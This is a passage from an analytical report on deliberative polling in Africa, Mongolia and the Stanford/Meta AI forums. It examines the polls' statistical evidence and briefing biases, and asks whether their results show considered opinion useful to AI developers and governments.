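A better poll would still not show whether the exceptions are fair. They benefit a dead man's relatives, among others, at the expense of widows, who will be a minority in any random sample. An AI developer would face the same problem if it asked people in Nsanje how a chatbot should advise a widow about her land. The company could learn from their considered opinions what custom she is likely to face and why her neighbours defend it, but those opinions would not establish that the chatbot should tell her to give up the land.

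### Trust in the government

The Malawian researchers conclude that the two communities had high trust in the government. Participants rated their belief that the government would take their suggestions seriously at about 7.5 on average, both before and after deliberation. Their confidence that it would use the results was 7.1 before and 7.5 after. But Ahuja found a "pervasive lack of faith in government" in the transcripts of almost all the groups from the same poll. One participant blamed the lack of schools and clinics on leaders who "hate Nyachikadza people". Another accused charities and the government of torturing the lowland community.

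Both findings could be accurate, because the survey questions were narrow. Someone can expect officials to read a report from an event those officials supported and still not trust them with her land. Ahuja also reports that ratings of trust in the government's ability stayed around 5 out of 10, so the result seems to depend on which questions count as measuring trust. The people who complained in the discussions may also have been unusually angry, and the published averages do not separate lowland and upland results.

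The questions the researchers relied on were especially likely to draw answers meant to please. At the end of the event, an interviewer working for the organisers asked participants whether it would achieve anything, and saying no would have been rather rude. Participants had less reason to be polite in the discussions, and their complaints there match the experience of lowland residents, whose services the government had cut off.

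The reported figures are also inconsistent. Participants' confidence that their own community would use the results reportedly rose by 1.21 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (p = 0.018), which implies a standard error of about 0.5. That is larger than 468 pairs of answers on this scale could produce, so either most participants did not answer the question both times or the table contains an error. The evidence is too weak to support the researchers' interpretation of the increase as an endorsement of deliberative polling.

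### The Tanzanian experiment

In the Tanzanian poll on natural gas, Sandefur and colleagues tested directly whether deliberation changes opinion. They surveyed 2,001 adults in 200 rural and urban neighbourhoods, ten in each, and gave everyone a mobile phone for the follow-up. They then randomly chose 100 of the neighbourhoods and invited seven of the ten people in each to watch a 30-minute video on the arguments for and against different gas policies. Politicians from all three major parties helped approve the script. All 702 people invited watched the video.

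From those 702, the researchers randomly invited 401 to Dar es Salaam for two days of small-group discussion and questions to experts, and 370 went. This created four groups to compare:

- about 1,000 people in neighbourhoods where nobody saw the video, who formed the control group
- about 300 people who did not see it but lived near people who did
- about 300 people who only saw the video
- 401 people whom the researchers also invited to deliberate

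Interviewers telephoned everyone weeks after the event and reached 93 percent. To limit false positives, the researchers combined the survey questions into six measures and registered these in advance. The table shows the difference from the control group in standard deviations. A rise of 0.27 would move a person from the middle of public opinion to above about 61 percent of the public.

| Measure | Video only | Video and deliberation |
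|---|---|---|
| Support for extracting gas and selling it abroad | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Support for saving the revenue, not spending it | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Support for paying the revenue to households in cash | −0.01 | −0.29 |
| Support for spending on social services over infrastructure | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Knowledge of the gas discovery | 0.13 | 0.33 |

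The video alone taught people something but had no detectable effect on their opinions. For gas exports, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.12, so the video could have had a small effect but not one as large as deliberation's. Deliberation clearly changed opinion on exports, cash payments and social services. The evidence that it increased support for transparency was borderline. The shift towards social services is about 0.3 standard deviations in the text but 0.13 in the table.

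The control group also took both surveys, so neither repeated questioning nor national events can explain these differences. Deliberators were about 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer the follow-up call, which could have distorted the results. In the researchers' worst-case calculations, the effect on exports stayed between 0.21 and 0.33.

Sandefur and colleagues conclude that deliberation, not information, changed opinions. The experiment supports a slightly weaker claim, because the people who went to Dar es Salaam also questioned experts for two days and learned more than those who had only seen the video. The researchers describe the two gains in knowledge as statistically indistinguishable, but the standard errors in their table suggest the difference is real. The event may therefore have changed minds partly through better or more recent information. Separating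 the effect of information from that of argument would require another group that heard the experts' answers but held no discussions.

In Tanzania, watching a balanced video in full did not change people's opinions. This still matters for an AI developer who hopes to get informed opinions without the expense of deliberation by adding a short explanatory video to an online survey.

A wish to please is also a poor explanation for the changes in opinion. The calls came weeks later, when participants had less reason to flatter anyone, and the changes did not follow the views of the powerful. The researchers put eight of the questions to 124 officials, academics, charity staff and other members of the elite in Dar es Salaam. Deliberation moved ordinary citizens further from this elite on selling gas, spending on services and international oversight, but closer to it on cash payments. The Center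 for Global Development, which ran the study, had published a book in favour of such payments, although few participants can have known that.

Deliberation did not measurably change the average opinion on whether to save the money or spend it. Participants had seen how Norway limits its spending of oil revenue, and the International Monetary Fund's usual advice was to save. They still wanted to spend, as people in lowland Nsanje still wanted to stay. This preference is hard to dismiss as ignorance after two days of hearing the alternatives, though economists may think it is a mistake.

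Poorer and less knowledgeable participants changed about as much as the rest on most measures, which is more evidence against Hardin's view that deliberation is only for intellectuals. But men and women responded differently on two subjects. Deliberation raised men's support for transparency by 0.4 standard deviations more than women's, so the overall increase came almost entirely from men. It also moved men towards saving the gas revenue and women away from it, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations, and the average hardly changed. Men and women can therefore draw different conclusions from the same event, and a sample that is two-thirds male would give men's conclusions too much weight.

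The experiment also shows that a single survey may reveal little about people's opinions. A person's first answer on gas exports predicted almost nothing about their second. The coefficient linking the two was 0.007, where 1 would mean that the differences between people lasted in full and 0 that they disappeared. It was 0.07 for saving and 0.19 for cash payments. The change from face-to-face to telephone interviews probably lowered these figures, but they are still close to what Converse would have expected from people with no settled opinion. A developer that asked the same people an unfamiliar question about a chatbot might get answers no more stable than these. A second follow-up call could have shown whether the deliberators' opinions became more stable after deliberation.

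### Town halls in Malawi in 2026

The Nsanje study had no control group, but a more recent study in two other parts of southern Malawi did. The Institute for Democratic Engagement and Accountability (IDEA) at Ohio State University organised meetings at which local representatives deliberated with their member of parliament. IDEA's *Deliberative Town Halls and Development Priorities in Malawi* (2026), published before the fieldwork, explains that politicians have reason to pay for quick, visible projects that the next flood washes away. The researchers wanted to know whether deliberation would make people favour more durable projects.

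The participants were members of village development committees, not a random sample of the public. These committees are made up of elected volunteers who pass on their villages' needs to local government. Interviewers surveyed one member from each registered village, 164 in the constituency of Machinga East and 126 in Mulanje Bale, then flipped a coin to decide whether to invite that person. Members could supply their own coin, which helped make the selection visibly fair, but a coin toss leaves no record that anyone can check later.

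Deliberation had little room to change people's priorities. IDEA's *Climate, Development, and the Future of Democratic Accountability* reports that 86 percent of members in Machinga East and 91 percent in Mulanje Bale already leaned towards durable projects. Interviewers also asked members to choose between giving all villages boreholes that might often fail and giving only half the villages dependable ones. In both places, more than nine in ten chose the dependable boreholes, even though their own village might have gone without.

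In Machinga East, the meeting had no statistically significant effect on any outcome the researchers measured. In Mulanje Bale, invited members rated their MP's performance 0.64 points higher on a five-point scale than uninvited members did. They also rated their committees' influence over the constituency's development fund 0.55 points higher on a four-point scale. The published summary does not mention an effect on priorities in either place.

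The increase in approval could reflect a considered judgement of the MP or gratitude for the invitation. A coin toss decided both who deliberated and who met the MP, so comparing the groups can't separate these explanations. Everyone who attended and answered the follow-up survey wanted more such meetings, but this doesn't show that their opinions were informed either, because people can enjoy a meeting without learning from it.

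The researchers had expected hardship to make people favour quick results, but these committee members preferred durable projects before anyone briefed them. They dealt with roads and boreholes all the time, and may have thought these choices through years earlier. If so, deliberation should change opinion least on subjects that people already know well and most on unfamiliar ones, such as gas exports or AI. Deliberation is then more valuable for AI, but the briefing and the experts also have more influence over the result.

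### Whether the new opinions last

The polls in Uganda, Tamale and Nsanje last measured opinions at the event, so they can't show whether changes in opinion lasted longer than a weekend. The Tanzanian effects lasted at least some weeks. IDEA finished its fieldwork in May 2026, about a month after the meeting in Machinga East, so its results are also short-term.

An opinion can be sincere even if it later fades. A participant may forget the experts' answers within a year and return to her old view, but her answer at the event would still show what she thought when she was well informed. If she changed back within a few days, while she still remembered the facts, that would suggest she had been trying to please someone or had followed the group's mood. Organisers could test this cheaply by telephoning participants a week after the event and again at six months, asking for their opinions and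 repeating the same knowledge questions each time.

In Tanzania, the new opinions also showed no sign of spreading to people who lived near participants. A government or company that acts on considered opinions may therefore face a public that still holds the old ones, and will have to explain its decision to people who never heard the arguments.

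## What deliberation about AI found in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Turkey

Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta held a forum on AI in India, Nigeria, South Africa, Saudi Arabia and Turkey in October 2024. Two more forums in November 2025 covered India and the United States. If deliberation changes opinion most on unfamiliar subjects, it should have changed many participants' minds in the five countries.

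### Five national forums on AI agents

The 887 participants in 2024 talked only with people from their own country, in English, Hindi, Turkish or Arabic. The organisers also recruited each national sample separately, so the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats the event as five independent deliberations. A control group of 1,033 people took both surveys.

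Participants rated nineteen proposals and received arguments for and against them. CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, summarises their preferences in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*. They wanted users to actively choose what an agent remembers, instead of having it remember by default or ask only once. They wanted agents to be open about the tasks they complete, to ask clarifying questions before producing an answer, and to tell users when they are responding to emotional cues. They found it more acceptable for an agent to help with someone's personal relationships if the other person knew about it.

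*Deliberating AI in India*, a conference paper by Serban, describes a national deliberation that closely matches the Indian part of this forum. It began with a baseline survey of 1,068 people. The treatment and control groups had 570 members between them, and 271 people, about a quarter of the original sample, completed the final survey after deliberating. This is not a turnout rate, because the organisers may not have invited everyone they surveyed, but people who gave up a weekend to discuss AI were probably more interested in it than the rest.

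The largest change in India was a 17.9 percent rise in approval for letting users select and update what an AI remembers. Participants also became more favourable to agents that nudge users and less favourable to agents that act on their own without being transparent. Opinions differed by age but not by gender.

The published summaries of the 2024 forum differ in emphasis. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these regions supports "a vision for personalized AI", as long as users have transparency and control. CDDRL's summary puts the conditions first and adds that participants were uncomfortable with agents completing tasks in ways they could not see. Both summaries fit the results, but a product team that read only Meta's might treat the conditions as minor.

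The agenda also favoured Meta's reading. One of the two guiding questions was how AI agents should provide "proactive, personalized experiences", which presupposes that they should. Participants could reject individual proposals, but the question steered them towards discussing how best to personalise agents rather than whether to do so.

Pooling results from different countries can also hide disagreement. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants favoured human-like agents that can respond to emotional cues. According to Serban, Indians were more cautious about human-like interaction and relationships than about personalisation, and before deliberating they were least excited about using AI socially.

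### Whether AI has a positive effect on people's lives

Since 2023, the lab has asked participants in every forum on generative AI whether AI has a positive impact on their everyday life, work environment and personal life. It combines the three answers into one measure. The table gives the share of participants who saw a positive impact.

| Forum | Country | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6% | 81.7% |
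| 2023 | Spain | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8% | 54.4% |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2% | 88.7% |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0% | 87.8% |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| 2024 | India | 71.3% | 83.1% |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7% | 63.8% |
| 2025 | India | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2% | 47.2% |

The share who saw a positive impact rose in every country. In Nigeria and Turkey, the proportion who did not see one fell by about half. South Africa's share rose by only about 1 point, although it was the lowest of the five in 2024. With such small national samples, however, chance could shift a change like this by roughly 7 points in either direction, so the true figure for South Africa could be anywhere from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 8. A rise of 8 would put it level with Saudi Arabia.

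Online recruitment helps explain why the shares were so high to begin with. CDDRL notes that large majorities of the 2024 participants had already used AI. The 88.7 percent in Nigeria therefore applies to Nigerians who were online, mostly knew AI and were willing to spend a weekend on it. Online recruitment is a weaker explanation for the rises, because the same kind of people answered both times. But people who volunteer for an event about AI may also be more easily impressed by AI.

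Learning probably accounts for part of the rises. In 2025 the lab asked Indians and Americans the same five factual questions about AI. Among the Americans, average scores rose by 13 points and the share who saw a positive impact rose by 9 points. Among the Indians, the increases were 6 and 5 points. Two countries are far too few to establish a link, but the pattern is consistent with people warming to AI as they understand it better.

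More participants had also used AI by the end of the forums. In Turkey, the share rose from nearly 70 percent before the 2024 forum to 84 percent afterwards. For the 2023 forum, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) found increases of 7 to 12 points in all four countries. Someone who tries a chatbot because of the forum and finds it useful has a good reason to rate it more highly, but this is different from having weighed the arguments, and a company would value it for different purposes.

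The more worrying possibility is that the briefings were slanted. Meta develops the educational materials with the lab and outside experts, and it sells the kind of product under discussion. Opinions moved in some ways that would suit Meta and in others that would not. After the 2024 forum, more participants agreed that agents save companies time and make people more creative, and fewer agreed that proactive agents are intrusive. But fewer also believed that AI would make people less lonely, which is a large part of a companion chatbot's appeal. In 2023, the statement that gained the most support across the four countries was that chatbots replicate biases in their training data.

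If the briefing materials were the same everywhere, the South African result is also evidence against a simple effect of the briefing. Translation would not explain the difference between South Africans and Nigerians, since both groups probably deliberated in English. Perhaps talk of efficiency sounds more threatening in South Africa, where about a third of the workforce is unemployed. The discussions might show whether participants said so.

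Data from the 1,033 people in the control group could resolve much of the uncertainty about whether deliberation caused the rises. If the control group's share had also risen by 10 points, deliberation would explain little of the rise among participants. The lab's table covers only participants, so it shows only how their responses differed before and after. Adding the same figures for the control group would make the table much more informative.

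### What the control groups show

For the 2023 forum, Chang and colleagues did make this comparison, on the policy proposals. They calculated:

net change = (participants' rating after − before) − (controls' rating after − before)

The net change was statistically significant on seven proposals in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect, about two of the 36 proposals in each country would still show a significant change by chance. Deliberation therefore almost certainly changed some opinions in Spain, and very probably in Germany and Brazil, but the American result could be due to chance.

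The organisers assigned people to the two groups at random, but only 39 percent of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74 percent of controls completed the final survey. Participants may therefore have differed from the controls in ways that affected how their opinions developed. Comparing everyone who was invited with the controls, as the Tanzanian researchers did, would avoid this problem, but requires a final survey of the people who didn't take part.

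In Germany, participants already differed significantly from the controls on 13 of the 36 proposals before the event. On at least four of the eight proposals with a significant net change, they started well above or below the controls and then moved towards them. For example, they started 0.7 points less favourable than the controls to chatbots that rely mainly on the user's national organisations for information, and their net change was +1.0. Deliberation may have caused these shifts, but if the initial gaps were partly due to chance, they would have shrunk anyway.

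The results from Brazil, the only middle-income country in that forum, are more convincing because some of the largest changes went the other way. Brazilian participants started out 0.67 points less favourable than the controls to chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user, and their net change was −1.15, so the gap grew. They also turned against chatbots that are as human-like as possible without the user's knowledge (−0.52), and against using AI to help with a relationship when the other person does not know (−0.73). All three uses conceal something from someone, so this controlled comparison supports the 2024 finding that participants in middle-income countries want to know what an AI is doing.

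Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, used the controls to study a different effect, whether deliberation changes who agrees with whom. If every participant raises a rating by one point, the average moves but the most enthusiastic person is still the most enthusiastic. To detect reshuffling, the researchers used a statistic called Kendall's τ (tau). It compares every possible pair of participants before and after the event:

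τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

A τ of 1 means that people's answers stayed in the same order from the first time to the second, and a τ of 0 means that the order of the first answers doesn't help predict the order of the second. On a typical question in the 2023 forum, τ was 0.385 among controls and 0.327 among participants. It was lower among participants on 41 of the 44 questions. The pattern was the same in Meta's 2022 forum on bullying in virtual worlds, which had more than 6,000 participants from 32 countries.

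Goyal and colleagues take the extra reshuffling as a possible sign that people reconsidered their views rather than just drifting with the group. That is plausible, but the effect is small. Converted from τ, about 34 in 100 pairs swapped order among people who deliberated, compared with about 31 among people who only answered the same survey twice. Random answers would swap 50. So most of the movement between the two surveys had nothing to do with deliberation, and the instability that Converse found in 1964 seems to apply to opinions about chatbots. The measure also cannot distinguish a change of mind from a careless answer at the end of a long weekend.

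Participants' answers became less spread out on 40 of the 44 questions, but so did controls' answers on nearly all of them, even though the controls did not deliberate. The narrowing alone therefore doesn't show that deliberation produced consensus.

### Indians and Americans on AI agents

The Industry-Wide Forum of November 2025 had 503 Indian and American participants and six corporate partners, including Meta. Having several sponsors makes it harder for any one to shape the agenda around its own product, although all six have an interest in people using AI agents. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, the outsiders who vetted the briefing included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and academics from Ashoka University and the Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, both in India. Some of these outsiders also answered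 participants' questions.

Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial tasks. They became more open to these higher-risk uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports that participants in both countries preferred agents adapted to their culture over standardised ones. They wanted an agent to ask about their norms rather than infer them from their language or location.

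These summaries describe the two countries together and without figures, so they show what participants agreed on but not how much support it had in each country. A statement that "participants in both countries favored" something could mean 51 percent in one and 90 percent in the other. The forum on AI glasses, which Meta and the lab held in the same month, allows a proper comparison.

### Indians and Americans on AI glasses

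The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) published its results on AI glasses in June. The American sample had 319 participants and the Indian sample had 261. Both groups considered the same proposals, and the table shows the share in favour of ten of them before and after deliberation.

| Proposal | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses always process the surroundings and decide what to capture | 52.5% → 39.4% | 18.2% → 16.0% |
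| Glasses choose what to capture but ask the wearer first | 70.1% → 76.1% | 41.3% → 46.0% |
| Glasses capture only when the wearer tells them to | 81.0% → 81.2% | 72.5% → 85.5% |
| In public, people decide for themselves how to use them | 73.3% → 71.4% | 59.2% → 67.9% |
| In public, governments decide | 64.9% → 74.1% | 31.6% → 38.9% |
| In public, companies decide | 57.6% → 53.3% | 22.7% → 23.9% |
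| In public, the AI assistant on the glasses decides | 62.4% → 50.0% | 21.5% → 19.6% |
| At work or school, the institution decides | 75.0% → 79.6% | 62.7% → 80.4% |
| At work or school, governments decide | 65.8% → 70.5% | 30.4% → 36.0% |
| In private, governments decide | 53.2% → 47.3% | 14.9% → 15.2% |

(The text of the Indian report gives 29.4 percent for always-on capture after deliberation. The 39.4 in its table is almost certainly right, because the shares there add up to 100.)

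Indian and American participants ended up agreeing that the wearer should control what the glasses capture and that workplaces and schools should set their own rules. They disagreed most about the role of government. Nearly three-quarters of the Indians wanted the government to decide how people use the glasses in public, compared with fewer than four in ten Americans. One Indian participant called the government the "strongest authority" on public affairs, while Americans doubted their government's motives and competence.

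Deliberation seems to have changed Indians' order of preference on this question. Before it, they rated individual choice in public well above government rules, by 7.4 to 6.5 out of 10. Afterwards, the two were almost level, with government rules at 7.0 and individual choice at 6.9. Meta's *2025 Community Forum on Wearables* fairly describes this as a slight preference for governments. Because Meta sells the glasses, it is very unlikely to have arranged a shift towards government rules.

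Whether discussion brought India and the United States closer depends on how one measures the gap. The countries' average ratings moved closer on 17 of the 27 proposals about what the glasses capture and who sets the rules, and further apart on the other 10. The typical gap shrank only from 1.80 points to 1.66. The countries converged most clearly on letting the AI assistant decide in public, where Indian support fell sharply towards the low American level. Indians and Americans also moved towards each other on individual choice. The gap on government rules in public widened slightly, from 2.5 points to 2.8, but this could be chance.

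However, Indian participants gave higher ratings to nearly everything. After deliberation, at least half wanted individuals to decide about public use, and at least half said the same of companies, of governments and of the AI assistant. These can't all have the final say. The high ratings may partly reflect acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with whatever a question proposes, which varies between countries. Some participants may also have wanted several authorities to share the decision, but the survey gave them no way to say so.

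A rough correction is to compare each rating with the same country's average for the five proposals about public use. Before deliberation, Indians rated government rules 0.3 points above their average and Americans 0.2 below theirs. Afterwards, Indians were 1.3 above and Americans 0.2 above. The corrected gap between the countries therefore grew from 0.5 to 1.1 points, though it remained much smaller than the raw gap of 2.8. The apparent agreement on individual choice also disappears, because Americans rated it 3.0 points above their average and Indians only 1.1. So deliberation probably did not bring the two publics closer on who should make the rules, even though their raw ratings converged on most proposals.

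The Indian participants were also younger than the Americans, with an average age of 32 against 48, and more urban, with 63 percent living in cities compared with a third of the Americans. Urban Americans were initially more favourable to always-on glasses than rural Americans, averaging 3.9 against 2.0. But giving the American sample the Indian sample's mix of urban, suburban and rural residents would raise its initial average only from 3.1 to 3.4, still far below the Indian average of 5.7. Familiarity with AI may explain more of the gap. Many of the Indians used AI tools for hours a day, while 58 percent of the Americans never used them for work or study.

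The Indians were also less likely to admit that they had no opinion. Before deliberation, between 2 and 5 percent of them chose "don't know" or gave no answer on each of these 27 proposals, compared with 7 to 15 percent of Americans. Both groups knew about the same amount at that stage, averaging about 37 percent on the factual questions.

| Question | India, before and after | United States, before and after |
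|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 57.0% → 74.7% | 51.2% → 78.7% |
| What AI wearables are | 35.2% → 33.4% | 46.1% → 60.3% |
| What a hallucination is (a false statement by a chatbot) | 39.0% → 47.9% | 38.4% → 55.0% |
| What data language models use | 16.6% → 15.8% | 12.0% → 13.4% |
| How AI models learn | 38.4% → 42.3% | 40.0% → 47.2% |

After a forum about AI wearables, two-thirds of the Indian participants could not pick out the best description of them. Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because 85 percent of the Indians had used a chatbot that answered questions about the briefing, compared with 57 percent of the Americans. The Hindi wording of the question or the answers may have been at fault, since participants almost certainly knew that the subject was glasses. If the wording was not at fault, the considered opinions in the first table were based on a poor understanding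 of the product. Cognitive interviews would show whether the wording was the problem.

Half of the Indian participants also agreed that the discussion platform "sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions", compared with a fifth of the Americans. This could be acquiescence again, since over 90 percent of the Indians agreed that they had learned a lot about people very different from themselves. But the software nudges people to speak and to consider both sides, and some may have felt pressured. The lab could check by asking a random half of the participants the opposite question, whether the platform stayed neutral. If half of them agreed with that too, the original answer would be very weak evidence that participants thought the platform was trying to influence them.

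Both countries had control groups that took both surveys, but the lab's reports compare those groups with the participants only at the start. The changes in the tables therefore include any that would have happened without deliberation. Repeated questioning probably doesn't explain the fall in Indian support for always-on capture, which was 1.27 points on the rating scale, but it might explain many of the smaller changes.

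### What participants argued

The numbers alone don't show why Indians turned against always-on glasses, but the lab's reports on the glasses quote participants to explain the results. The Indian participants quoted worried that constant recording would invade other people's privacy and that someone could leak or misuse the data. Participants made an exception for people with disabilities, who might need glasses that interpret their surroundings without asking permission each time.

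These quotations are weak evidence of how Indians reasoned, because four of the six in the Indian report also appear word for word in the American one. The two countries deliberated separately, in Hindi and English, so each shared remark must have come from only one of them, but readers cannot tell which. The lab probably wrote a joint report and then divided it.

There seems to be no published analysis of the arguments in the 2024 forum comparable to Chen's study of the Tamale transcripts. CDDRL expects future reports to cover participants' reasoning, and Meta is supporting independent researchers around the world to evaluate its forum data. Goyal and colleagues could not link arguments to opinions in the Meta forums they studied because the transcripts did not match the survey questions closely enough.

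A language model classified 6,232 statements from 116 groups at a 2021 forum of American students on political reform, the climate and the economy. It recorded whether each statement supported the proposal, included an example or anecdote, or introduced a new idea. Groups that voiced more support for a proposal moved further in favour of it. A change in the average statement from neutral to supportive was associated with a rise in support of 1.6 points out of 10, and of 1.2 points among members who had said nothing on that proposal. The association was stronger when speakers gave examples, but new ideas made no detectable difference.

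This does not prove that the statements changed anyone's mind, because a good briefing could have led people both to speak in favour and to raise their ratings. But if examples persuade more than novelty does, people with little schooling are not at an obvious disadvantage, since anyone can describe what happened to a neighbour. Participants' limited experience of AI agents may matter more. Nobody has tested either point in a forum on AI in a middle-income country.

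### Questions about values and questions about products

The 2023 agenda was in some ways the most useful for eliciting values. It covered what a chatbot should do when values conflict, including whether it may offend people, whether users may have romantic relationships with it, and whose perspective it should give on a disputed topic. One proposal was that chatbots should draw on the perspectives of the user's national organisations, regardless of those organisations' human rights records or treatment of marginalised groups. Another was that chatbots should do so only if the perspectives are consistent with fundamental human rights.

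Before deliberation, German participants on average rated the proposal without the human rights condition at 4.2 and the one with it at 6.6. Brazilians rated both at 6.2. Acquiescence may explain some of this difference, but a developer would need to know about this kind of disagreement before writing one set of rules for the whole world.

The 2024 forum covered five new countries and took up narrower questions. In its release, the lab describes this as a step from foundational principles to specific trade-offs over personalisation and human-like AI. Indians, Nigerians and Saudis said how an agent should remember their preferences, but the published accounts of the agenda mention nothing like the question about human rights. Their support for "culturally tailored" agents does not show how they would answer that question. An agent could adapt to Saudi culture by using polite forms of address,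 or by refusing to tell a woman about rights that the authorities would prefer her not to claim, and someone who approves of the first might be appalled by the second.

Such a question would be harder to ask in Saudi Arabia, where courts have imprisoned people for what they posted online. Participants might avoid answering honestly in a video discussion with strangers, and perhaps even in a survey that organisers call confidential. The method protects participants from pressure by neighbours and moderators, but it does little to reassure someone who fears the state. Questions about how often an AI agent should ask for permission are safer, which is one reason to trust the Saudi results on them.

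The forum on glasses covered a question of values, who should make the rules, and allowed answers that Meta might dislike. But all three proposals about recording were written from the wearer's point of view. The glasses would capture "my environment" on their own, ask "me" first, or wait until "I" direct them. None gave a say to the person being recorded. The strong support for user control therefore shows that people want the wearer to be in charge of the device, but not that they want the wearer to be free to film strangers. Many participants brought up bystanders' privacy, but no proposal let them vote on it.

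The sixth round of the Global Dialogues and the Industry-Wide Forum had a similar focus. The Collective Intelligence Project listed convenience, privacy, speed, efficacy and oversight as the competing values in decisions about agents. These all matter to the person using the agent, but the list leaves out fairness to people who deal with someone else's agent, such as a shopkeeper who has to bargain with software or a clerk who loses work to it.

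## What governments and AI companies do with the results

In 2017 Mongolia became the first country to require deliberative polls by law. Its parliament must hold one before amending certain parts of the constitution, but it doesn't have to follow the results. The districts in Uganda and the city in Ghana also had no duty to act on their results, and the companies that sponsor forums on AI don't either. Companies that recruit participants in several countries also have to decide whose answer counts when the countries disagree.

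### A mayor's promise in Ulaanbaatar

Fishkin agreed to help with the 2015 poll on infrastructure projects in Ulaanbaatar, the capital, on condition that both main parties joined the advisory committee. Mayor E. Bat-Uul of the Democratic Party and Gombojav Zandanshatar of the Mongolian People's Party co-chaired the committee.

Local media had reported that the mayor wanted a metro, according to Stanford News' *Collaboration at Stanford leads to Mongolian parliament passing law*. Support for the metro dropped once participants saw what it would cost, and they ranked heating and insulation for schools first. Dorjkhuu (2016), one of the moderators, reports final ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.94 for school heating, 0.93 for protecting two rivers and 0.92 for a recycling park. These three ratings are too close for their order to mean much, but the drop in support for the metro did go against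 what the mayor reportedly wanted.

The Deliberative Democracy Lab records that the mayor pledged during the event to carry out the participants' priorities. Afterwards he ordered the city's borrowing to follow their ranking, though no law required him to. Because he had made the promise before he knew the results, he could not easily reinterpret them, and anyone could compare the city's spending with the list. But such a promise depends on one politician staying in office.

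### Who set the agenda for the constitution

Zandanshatar had met Fishkin while visiting Stanford and translated one of his books into Mongolian. He used the success in Ulaanbaatar to persuade parliament to pass the Law on Deliberative Polling in February 2017. Parliament must now hold a deliberative poll before it amends the constitution's provisions on parliament, the president or the prime minister. The law also covers some local projects and the planning of some public spaces, according to the Deliberative Democracy Lab. UNDP's *Rebuilding Trust Through Participation* (2025) reports that a rural district has since tried the method and plans to keep using it.

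The first poll under the law took place in April 2017. The People's Party held 65 of the 76 seats in parliament, enough to amend the constitution by itself. Munkhsaikhan Odonkhuu, a Mongolian law professor, objected in ConstitutionNet that the ruling party had appointed all eight members of the Deliberative Council, the body running the poll, and had chosen its six themes in advance. The law required the members to be independent professionals but did not properly protect their independence.

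Odonkhuu also thought the briefing was unbalanced. It had five pages on a proposed State Control Organisation, described as "the best model", and one or two on each of the other 13 issues. He quoted three survey questions that he considered leading.

*Deliberative Polling for Constitutional Change in Mongolia* (Fishkin and Zandanshatar, 2017) replies that two of those questions were not in the questionnaire and that the third had lost its balanced introduction. If so, that part of the criticism fails. Their defence of the briefing is weaker. They say it ran to 59 pages and set out the arguments for and against each proposal side by side, but this doesn't explain why one proposal got so much more space. They also say that participants received the booklet "either before the weekend or on arrival", which comes close to conceding Odonkhuu's complaint that it arrived too late. They answer that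 cross-party working groups prepared the agenda after public consultation, but they do not address who appointed the council.

Participants rejected one of the ruling party's main ideas, which is the best evidence that the party did not control the outcome. The table shows support for four proposals and what parliament eventually did about them.

| Proposal | Before | After | Constitution of 2019 |
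|---|---|---|---|
| Add a second chamber of parliament | 61% | 30% | Not adopted |
| Have parliament and local councils elect the president | 36% | 33% | Not adopted |
| Limit the president to a single six-year term | 61.5% | 41% | Adopted |
| Let the prime minister appoint and dismiss ministers | 57% | 73% | Adopted |

Participants had apparently thought about how a second chamber would work. The share who expected it to oversee the first chamber effectively fell from 70 to 38 percent, and more people came to believe that the same parties would control both. Support for the second chamber came mainly from the Democratic Party, and support for an indirectly elected president came mainly from the People's Party, so each party lost something it wanted. Neither proposal was in the draft amendment that followed.

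The draft amendment included a new body, the State Control Organisation. The politicians drafting the amendment treated participants' favourable answers to general questions about holding officials to account as support for this body, although the council had noted that participants had received information about ways to hold officials accountable, not about founding an organisation.

### What parliament adopted in 2019

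All 63 members of parliament present voted for the final amendments on 14 November 2019, according to News.MN's *Mongolian Constitution amended for second time* (2019). Zandanshatar, by then the speaker, wrote to Fishkin that "most of the major changes" could be traced to the key issues citizens discussed in the poll. The letter appears in Stanford University's *Deliberative Polling "Fosters Peace and Instigates Positive Change Among People of Mongolia"*.

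This claim is weaker than it sounds, because an amendment can address an issue that participants discussed and still contradict their conclusions. For example, parliament adopted a single six-year presidential term, which only 41 percent of participants supported after deliberation. Parliament also neglected some things that participants wanted. Nine of their ten highest-rated proposals concerned honest, accountable and merit-based government, including protection for the civil service and the courts. The courts did gain some independence from the president, but Participedia's *Nationwide Deliberative Polling on Constitutional Amendment of Mongolia, 2017*, a student's case study, finds that the amendments did little to protect the civil service from political interference.

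Even where parliament did what participants wanted, the poll may not have been the reason. *Mongolia's Long, Participatory Route to Constitutional Reforms* (Odonkhuu, 2020) describes other influences over two and a half years. More than 327,000 people commented on the first draft, and the next version dropped the plan for five branches of government, which included the State Control Organisation. The president then proposed a rival draft that would have increased his own powers. The prime minister's control over ministers, the reform that most clearly matched the poll, was also one of three Democratic Party demands in the final negotiations. The negotiators rejected another of those demands, an indirectly elected president.

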